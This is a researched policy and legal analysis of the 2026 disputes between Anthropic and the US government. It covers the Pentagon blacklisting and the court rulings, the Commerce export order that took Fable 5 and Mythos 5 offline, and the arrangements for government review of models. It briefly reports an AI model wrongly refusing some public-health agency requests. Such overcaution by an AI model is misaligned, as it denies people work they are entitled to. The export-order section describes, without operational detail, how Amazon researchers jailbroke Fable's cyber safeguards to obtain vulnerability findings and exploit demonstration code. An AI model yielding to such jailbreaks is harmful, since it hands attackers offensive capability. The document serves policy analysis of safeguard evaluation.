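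Some of Lin's inferences are weaker than others. She thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, but an official could believe both that a product was vital and that its maker was unreliable, and a supply risk matters most when the product is vital. Michael might also have hoped that a good contract would solve the problem, although the government undercut this explanation by telling the court that Anthropic could tamper with its models whatever the contract said. Neither explanation accounts for the breadth of the ban. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, for example, stopped using Claude even though its use posed no obvious military danger.

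Lin also found a Fifth Amendment violation. The amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. The label harmed Anthropic's reputation, and the ban removed its right to compete for federal work. The government showed no emergency to justify skipping the notice. A few days' warning might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to switch Claude off.

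Lin also held that the designation was arbitrary and that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition, which covers sabotage by "an adversary" and not open disagreement over contract terms. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling all agencies to stop using its products, because Lin thought its argument was insufficient.

### What the ruling left open

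Lin protected what Anthropic said about its limits. She did not decide whether a company's choice of limits is itself protected speech, as EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) points out. (The EFF, or Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a digital-rights group that filed briefs supporting Anthropic.)

A less outspoken company would have a harder time showing retaliation for speech. If a developer refused the same clause, told nobody outside the negotiations, and was then blacklisted, it could still object that it had no notice or that it did not fit the statute's definition. But it would have said little for the government to retaliate against. The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this because the government had not proved it, so a better-documented case might turn out differently.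 Her reasoning therefore gives a company some reason to argue with the Pentagon in public.

The government would not accept even the narrower protection, that the First Amendment bars it from ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. When Lin asked its lawyer at a hearing whether doing so would be a violation, he declined to answer yes or no.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

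Anthropic did much worse in Washington. On 8 April a panel of three judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 statute while they considered it, though they agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, two of the three, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

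On 25 September the panel ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that the continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk the statute covers, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The statutes' wording helps explain why the two courts could differ. Section 3252 refers to an adversary, while the 2018 statute covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon had less need to show that Anthropic was hostile. But the different definitions cannot explain the panel's additional holding that Hegseth had not violated the Constitution.

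Katsas and Rao are Trump appointees and Lin is a Biden appointee. George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, so the split is not purely partisan. Outside opinion favored Anthropic but did not decide the outcome. The docket lists about fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic at the main stage of the case, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google and another from 149 former judges, and one for the Pentagon.

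The ruling's critics think it gives officials too much freedom. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had described the threats that concerned it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. This criticism is expected from CCIA, which represents technology companies and had backed Anthropic in court, but the worry is reasonable. If a supplier's stubbornness and the opacity of its software are enough, nearly any AI developer that argues with the Pentagon could be excluded.

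On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, saying the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects it to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

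For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the commercial boycott. The government has signalled that it will appeal the ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Its earlier appeal against the injunction has been on hold since the two sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

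### Who should limit lawful military use

Hegseth's post contained insults, but also a serious argument that a supplier should not be able to forbid the military from doing something the law allows. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but they do not elect Anthropic's executives. Amodei himself accepts that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions.

The argument is also practical. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who wrote the only brief on the Pentagon's side, complains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the military depends on a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a swarm of incoming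 drones can't wait for Anthropic to answer a call.

AI also differs from most of what the Pentagon buys because its makers train it to behave in certain ways that are hard to inspect. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*). The Pentagon also has only a few frontier developers to choose from, and if they all insisted on the same limits, they would in effect be making military policy.

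These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic and Lin both agreed that it didn't have to. But they don't justify making the Treasury stop using Claude or telling Boeing that it can't use Claude to write marketing copy.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "lawful". Some surveillance is lawful only because Congress never imagined it was possible. The executive's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows, often in secret, and a court may not hear about it for years. An "all lawful uses" clause would therefore let the executive largely set its own limits where the law is out of date.

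The EFF thinks the Pentagon acted illegally, but it wants Congress to write the limits so that Americans' privacy doesn't depend on what a handful of officials and executives agree in private. A contract is a weak safeguard because Anthropic could drop its limits next year and cannot check whether the Pentagon respects them, and because the Pentagon found another supplier within hours. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. It would also meet Hegseth's objection, since elected legislators would have written it.

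But Congress had not passed such a statute when Anthropic had to answer. If the company had accepted the clause, its contract would no longer have limited surveillance any more than the law already did. The best case for its refusal is as a stopgap that Congress could replace with a law at any time, which is a more modest claim than a permanent right for developers to decide how a democracy fights.

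### How the Pentagon got so much leverage

Officials pressured Anthropic by using the government's power as a customer, which required no secret safety information. They seem to have known too little about Claude, since they began by claiming that Anthropic could shut it off in mid-operation. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether officials would abuse confidential reports, but it shows that they can do a lot of damage without them, and that a company may be safer when officials understand its product. The lawsuit helped because the government had to file its reasons on a public docket, where Anthropic could answer them.

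By threatening everyone who sold to the military, Hegseth could put at risk far more business than the Pentagon gave Anthropic. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. Most of the difference came from its business with other customers. Anthropic was suing for relief and so had a strong incentive to estimate high, but the government offered no competing figure.

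Anthropic still refused, which a company that cared only about money probably would not have done. It was also large enough to sue in two courts at once. A start-up with one big defence customer might have signed the clause, and nobody outside would have known about the dispute.

On the whole, the case supports the concentration argument. The president and one cabinet secretary decided before having the risk assessed, and they were reacting to a refusal and public criticism. But the courts gave Anthropic more protection than a strong version of the argument would predict. Lin suspended the broadest measures within five weeks, counting the seven days before her injunction took effect, and Anthropic stayed in business without giving up its two limits.

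The protection was still incomplete. The D.C. Circuit never suspended the designation it was reviewing, and the 180 days the Pentagon had allowed for removing Claude would have run out about three weeks before that court ruled. Lin's final judgment took six months, and it could not undo the OpenAI deal or bring back the partner that had switched models. Her injunction also did not stop the government from using another form of leverage in June, an export order against two of Anthropic's models.

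Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, much as Altman had feared for OpenAI. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic, presumably to warn other AI companies and defence contractors. Those companies know that Anthropic won in one court, lost in the other, and spent months in litigation over a contract it had offered to walk away from.

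## The export order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon hurt Anthropic without knowing anything secret about its models. The Commerce Department hurt the company in June 2026 because officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model. Amazon's chief executive told officials about the flaw on a Thursday, and by Friday night Anthropic had switched the model off worldwide.

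### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, where organisations use it to find and patch flaws in their own software. Fable 5 went on general sale, with classifiers that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests and many harmless ones.

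Security officials already distrusted the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and added about 50 more after the administration approved the list. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

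Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told Anthropic about the flaw first. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models worried him. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

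On Friday 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. It kept the models up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere, "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign nationals. By about 10 p.m. it had taken both models down for everybody.

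Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5, writing that the company had addressed the risks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

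### How one letter could do this

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian products that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. An exporter normally checks whether its product is on a public control list and whether the destination requires a licence. The Biden administration wrote a rule covering model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. So Commerce had no existing list entry to use against Fable.

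An "is informed" letter binds a single company immediately. Just Security explains that these letters usually concern dealings with specific business partners, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national.

The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export". Under the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, a company exports something by sending it out of the country, or by releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. If a company shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer in San Francisco, the law treats the design as exported to France. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

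Before the letter was public, some lawyers guessed that Commerce had used its powers over weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, which cited different provisions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that those provisions fit the case poorly.

One was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which lets BIS demand a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will end up serving military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. But Lutnick's order applied equally to customers in Canada and Japan. Commerce could answer that a customer anywhere might be working for Chinese military intelligence without Anthropic's knowledge, but Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.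 The regulation also requires BIS to presume that it will refuse applications, so Anthropic's right to apply for a licence was of little use.

The other was a provision on emerging technologies. It allows interim controls, including by private letter, on technologies that agencies have identified through a joint process with a public comment period, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office containing twelve questions, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported. He contrasted the letter imposing the controls with ordinary licence applications, which other departments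 review. That does not obviously answer the lawmakers' question, because the provision governs how a technology becomes subject to control in the first place.

This order would also have been harder for Anthropic to fight than the Pentagon's ban. Judge Lin had found the Pentagon's designation arbitrary, and people usually bring such claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. The code published by govinfo shows that Congress exempted export controls from that act's sections on judicial review. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are usually harder to win.

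### Whether using a model remotely is an export

When someone in Paris uses Fable, they send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, but the model's weights stay on those servers. Has Anthropic exported anything?

BIS's past positions suggest that giving someone access to Fable is not an export. In January 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told its clients that the bureau did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Fable users never see the model's weights, design or source code.

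Commerce might reply that people can copy a model by using it. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. It would be odd to treat chatbot answers more strictly.

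*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that a model's answers could be the export. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Some of those items are tools for cyberattacks, so a model's detailed instructions for building one might count as technology. But most of Fable's answers contained no such instructions. Commerce could justify cutting off every foreign user only if Fable's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

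The weights are an easier case because giving a foreign employee access to them probably is a release of technology. A ban on that access alone would not have affected Anthropic's customers, though it might have kept some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw from working on it.

Congress had been trying to close the same gap. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to restricted technology. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Sponsors have a reason to exaggerate the gap their bill would fill, and legislators sometimes pass bills only to clarify existing law. BIS's view is better evidence, because BIS had no reason to understate its powers.

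In June the bill was before the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. If it passed, Commerce would have a much stronger legal basis for an order like this one and would face little new restraint. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* requires Commerce to keep two committees informed of planned regulations, but not to get their approval. A private letter to one company is arguably not a regulation, so Commerce might not have to tell the committees about such a letter.

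Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein thought it had a plausible framework behind it, unlike the Pentagon's blacklisting. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

The weakness did not help Anthropic much. Lutnick required a licence for exporting or releasing the models. If remote use is neither an export nor a release, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers as long as it kept its foreign staff away from the weights. But if a court had later disagreed, the company would have faced criminal penalties.

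### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisory council and used to be the White House's AI czar, gave the main public defence of the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reproduces part of his post. The table compares his account, and the accounts officials gave Axios anonymously, with Anthropic's.

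| | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | It gave people the use of a cyber weapon | It was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work |
| The warning | Officials talked to the company for hours early on Friday | Officials called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details |
| The request | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Take both models down |
| The response | Amodei refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety | The company explained that other models could do the same things |
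| The order | A reluctant last resort | A disproportionate response, probably due to a misunderstanding |

Anthropic did refuse to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Bove notes that Politico also reported this. The claim that it refused to fix the flaw is less convincing. Anthropic spent about the next two weeks training the classifier that eventually blocked Amazon's technique. It could not have done that in 90 minutes, so officials were in practice asking it to pull the model. Sacks's post is also second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

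Anthropic has more evidence on how serious the flaw was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much smaller Anthropic model.

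Anthropic obviously wanted that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* concluded that the abilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

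The tests show that Amazon's particular results were harmless, but officials may have worried about what else the same method could get from a model this capable. Anthropic says it had planned for small failures. It had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. It says Amazon got into this safety margin and no further, and that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for Fable. If that is right, the safeguards more or less worked.

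Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing centre within Commerce. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials thought even extraordinarily strong safeguards were not good enough for this model. It is harder to explain why they would decide this the day after Amazon's call. Anthropic had told them several times about the planned release, and according to a source close to the company, they had not objected.

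One explanation is that the flaw was only part of the reason for the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would fit the NSA's earlier push for controls. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the flaw. If Chinese access was the real worry, officials had a much better reason for acting than the one they gave, but Anthropic could not address a concern it had not been told about.

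### Earlier reviews and other companies' models

The available evidence shows that Fable 5 was reviewed before launch, but not that the government approved it, as some critics of the order claim. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, writes that the United States and Britain both reviewed the model, and describes it as "reviewed and cleared". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and that none found a universal jailbreak. This was an extensive review by Anthropic's account, but the company does not say that either government approved the release, and US law had no procedure for approving it.

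Still, the reviews make the order look stranger. Officials had weeks to examine the safeguards, and Anthropic was open about expecting some narrow flaws. If such flaws were unacceptable, officials could have said so before the launch. According to Herrera and Nolan, the press reported that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build.

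Commerce reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos. This distinction is sensible in principle, because the same safeguard flaw matters more in a more dangerous model, but it works badly here because much weaker models could produce the demonstration that alarmed officials. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a national security control should have applied across the industry and that this one was used selectively against a "disfavored firm".

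There was some reason to suspect retaliation, because Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But he did not issue it, and Sacks said that anyone linking it to the earlier disputes was wrong. The evidence of retaliation is much weaker than in the Pentagon case, where officials had expressed their anger in the official record. OpenAI also faced some pressure. CEPA notes that the company limited the release of its own most advanced model, citing similar cyber concerns from the White House.

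### What Anthropic offered

When the controls came off, Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government:

1. **Early access.** Officials will get models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security before broad release, along with their safeguards, and Anthropic staff will help them run tests.
2. **Rapid information sharing.** Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
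3. **Joint research.** Dedicated teams will work on the government's priorities, and Anthropic will provide computing power for government testing.
4. **A common industry standard.** Anthropic will work with officials and competitors towards shared, voluntary rules for security and testing.

Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and spent ten weeks discussing the approach that became the executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary early access. But the company called its plans for joint research a substantial increase. It also made the offer while preparing to sell shares to the public, when investors would not have liked officials being able to switch off its best product at any moment.

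The immediate gain in safety was small. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but this barely hinders attackers if other models can do the same work. Fable also now wrongly flags more ordinary coding and debugging requests. During the shutdown, the Glasswing partners lost a tool they were using to protect their systems.

Customers abroad also had reason to worry that Washington could cut them off without warning. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that controls that are too strict push buyers towards foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to build them. He thinks controls that are too loose are also dangerous, and that no technical fix is permanent.

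The commitments could do more good than the classifier. A government tester who finds a serious flaw before release can get it fixed without shutting anything down. The most useful part may be a scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale in advance, Anthropic could have argued about a score instead of guessing what had alarmed the White House.

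But the commitments also give officials more leverage. Officials will now hear about flaws earlier and from the company itself, and a flaw is what set off the June order. Anthropic's list includes no promise by officials to show the company their evidence, give it reasonable time for a fix, or treat its rivals the same way. A developer that has just lost its best product for 18 days over a flaw it considered minor may set a higher bar for which flaws are "significant" enough to report. The scale would help only if officials agreed to be bound by it.

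Officials were fairly open about how they saw the new situation. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licensing. When a congressman asked in July how the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

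The exchange probably increased both safety and the government's leverage, but the added leverage is easier to see. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. A company that bargains its way out of an order learns what satisfied these officials this time, but its competitors learn little about what the rule is.

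### The customer that sued

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, the American litigation technology start-up Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). It wanted the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcing it in the meantime (The Next Web, 2026).

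Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that remote use of a model is not a release of technology. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic controls so that people can exchange books, films and news across borders. According to Harvard Law Review, that protection limits sanctions but not export controls. But the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited has an exception that refers to the same protection, so the argument may be stronger than it looks. A court would still have to decide whether an AI model is enough like a book to qualify.

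No court ruled on the order. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls and foreign access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Even a quick judge might not have ruled before the export order was lifted. The order lasted 18 days, while Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's ban 27 days after Hegseth announced it. Commerce could impose a similar order, get what it wants within three weeks and lift the order before anyone rules on whether using a model over the internet is an export.

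## Voluntary sharing of models and findings with the US government

In April 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use the AI model that was then best at finding and exploiting software flaws. By July it reportedly needed the government's approval to give another organisation access, although Congress had passed no law about it. Officials gained part of this influence through the June export order and the rest through arrangements that the White House calls voluntary.

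### When Anthropic chose for itself

Anthropic's Mythos Preview could reportedly find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model off general sale and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to a small group of critical-infrastructure providers. It also committed $100 million to help them repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI ran a comparable programme, Daybreak, for its own cyber model. Both companies picked the members themselves, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

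A bank on one of these lists could find security flaws in its own software before criminals did, and a security firm could offer customers something its competitors couldn't. An organisation that Anthropic left out had no way to appeal.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that Anthropic made a good choice that nobody could have forced it to make. The next model like Mythos might come from a company whose leaders prefer a fast, wide release, or from one that publishes its models' weights, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did in January 2025. Nobody can take published weights back. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos within weeks, so the public was relying on Anthropic's security as well as its judgement.

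The article also says that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos. That claim now looks too strong, since the Commerce Department forced two of the company's models offline in June. But Commerce had to stretch export law to do it, and Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days.

The government had declined to regulate frontier developers and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, so agencies that wanted Mythos depended on the goodwill of a company the government was fighting in court. The White House had come to treat Anthropic as both a risk and a necessity, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Meanwhile, Hegseth was telling Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, blamed the confusion on regulating by contract. One agency's failed negotiation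 had in effect become policy for the whole administration, and other agencies then wanted exceptions.

This dependence gave Anthropic some leverage of its own, but officials soon had an alternative. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

The government also gained some influence over Anthropic's choice of partners. In the spring, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government opposed giving Mythos to more companies because Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic told Axios that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing new partners with officials. By June it was showing them its list. No law required this, and Anthropic could have added the partners anyway, but it would have done so just as the White House was considering whether to help end the company's dispute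 with the Pentagon.

### What the order of 2 June set up

Before settling on voluntary sharing, the White House considered a tougher option. In early May, it was weighing a formal government review of all new models, while some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to block them. People at the leading companies told Axios they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

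That week the Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials were not blocking releases, but the reviews could affect how and when new models came out, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* pointed out.

Companies seem to have had some influence over the result. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The version Trump signed, Executive Order 14409 (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), allows 30 days. Several agencies develop the classified cyber test, and the NSA's director consults White House and cybersecurity officials before deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".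 The developer and the government then together choose the trusted partners that get a covered model early.

The 30-day period comes before release to the partners, so ordinary customers may have to wait longer. The order does not specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree about a partner. A developer that wants the final decision can choose not to participate, and the order sets no penalty for that.

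The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This prevents officials from using that section as their authority for a licensing scheme, but it doesn't promise that the government won't block a release. Elsewhere, the order preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and ten days later Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so even if it had promised not to block releases, Anthropic could not have sued over a breach of that promise.

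Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much it sets up, including the NSA's test and the review window. A later president or Congress could make the review compulsory much more easily once officials have the staff and procedures to review models.

There is a decent reason to give the NSA this job. No other federal agency has the skills and people to attack the best models and see what breaks, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). But outsiders can see very little of what the NSA does. The order is public, but the test and the score at which a model becomes "covered" are classified. An NSA director could set that score just below what one company's next model would get, and the company's competitors and Congress might never notice. There is no evidence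 that this has happened.

### Who approves the partners

On 26 June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had limited the launch at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration approved a wider launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

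The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees the export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to other AI developers. The timing is consistent with that view, and Altman plainly disliked the delay. But he might have agreed for other reasons, such as sharing some of the government's worries about hackers.

Even a small risk of an export order could have been enough to persuade OpenAI to agree to the two-week delay. Suppose the delay would cost the company $100 million and an order like Anthropic's would cost $1 billion (both figures are invented). Agreeing would then save OpenAI money if it thought refusal carried more than a 10% chance of such an order. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but officials didn't need to threaten it because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

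On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. Several AI models scanning the same software will find many of the same flaws, and the volunteers who maintain a free program can't deal with hundreds of duplicate reports. A clearinghouse can check the reports, remove the duplicates and get the worst flaws fixed first. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle used existing legal powers and had already started receiving reports. In its announcement, the White House named no participating companies and did not mention officials deciding who could use a model.

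Three days later, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration now decided who got frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that additions to the Glasswing and Daybreak lists would need explicit government approval. According to Quartz (2026), one of CNBC's sources said this would happen through Gold Eagle.

A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. This is not really a denial, because a government can leave a company free to release a model and still insist on approving the partners who get it early. The June order provides for officials to help choose those partners, but it describes collaboration, while CNBC's sources described something closer to a veto.

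The public evidence supports CNBC's sources on the main point, since OpenAI had shared its partner list and waited for approval. The claim about Gold Eagle is weaker because it comes from one anonymous source and nothing in the official announcement supports it.

Officials do have good reasons to check the partners. Anthropic cannot easily find out whether a foreign telecoms company has ties to Chinese intelligence, while the NSA may already know. A company that chooses its partners alone also has an incentive to favour its biggest customers.

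Officials who can approve partners could use that power to do favours. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence of anything like this, but if it happened, the excluded party might not know that a list of trusted partners existed.

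Approval also takes time, and Chinese developers do not have to wait for Washington to approve their customers. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had defended the export order a month earlier, called this "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the race if it bogged itself down.

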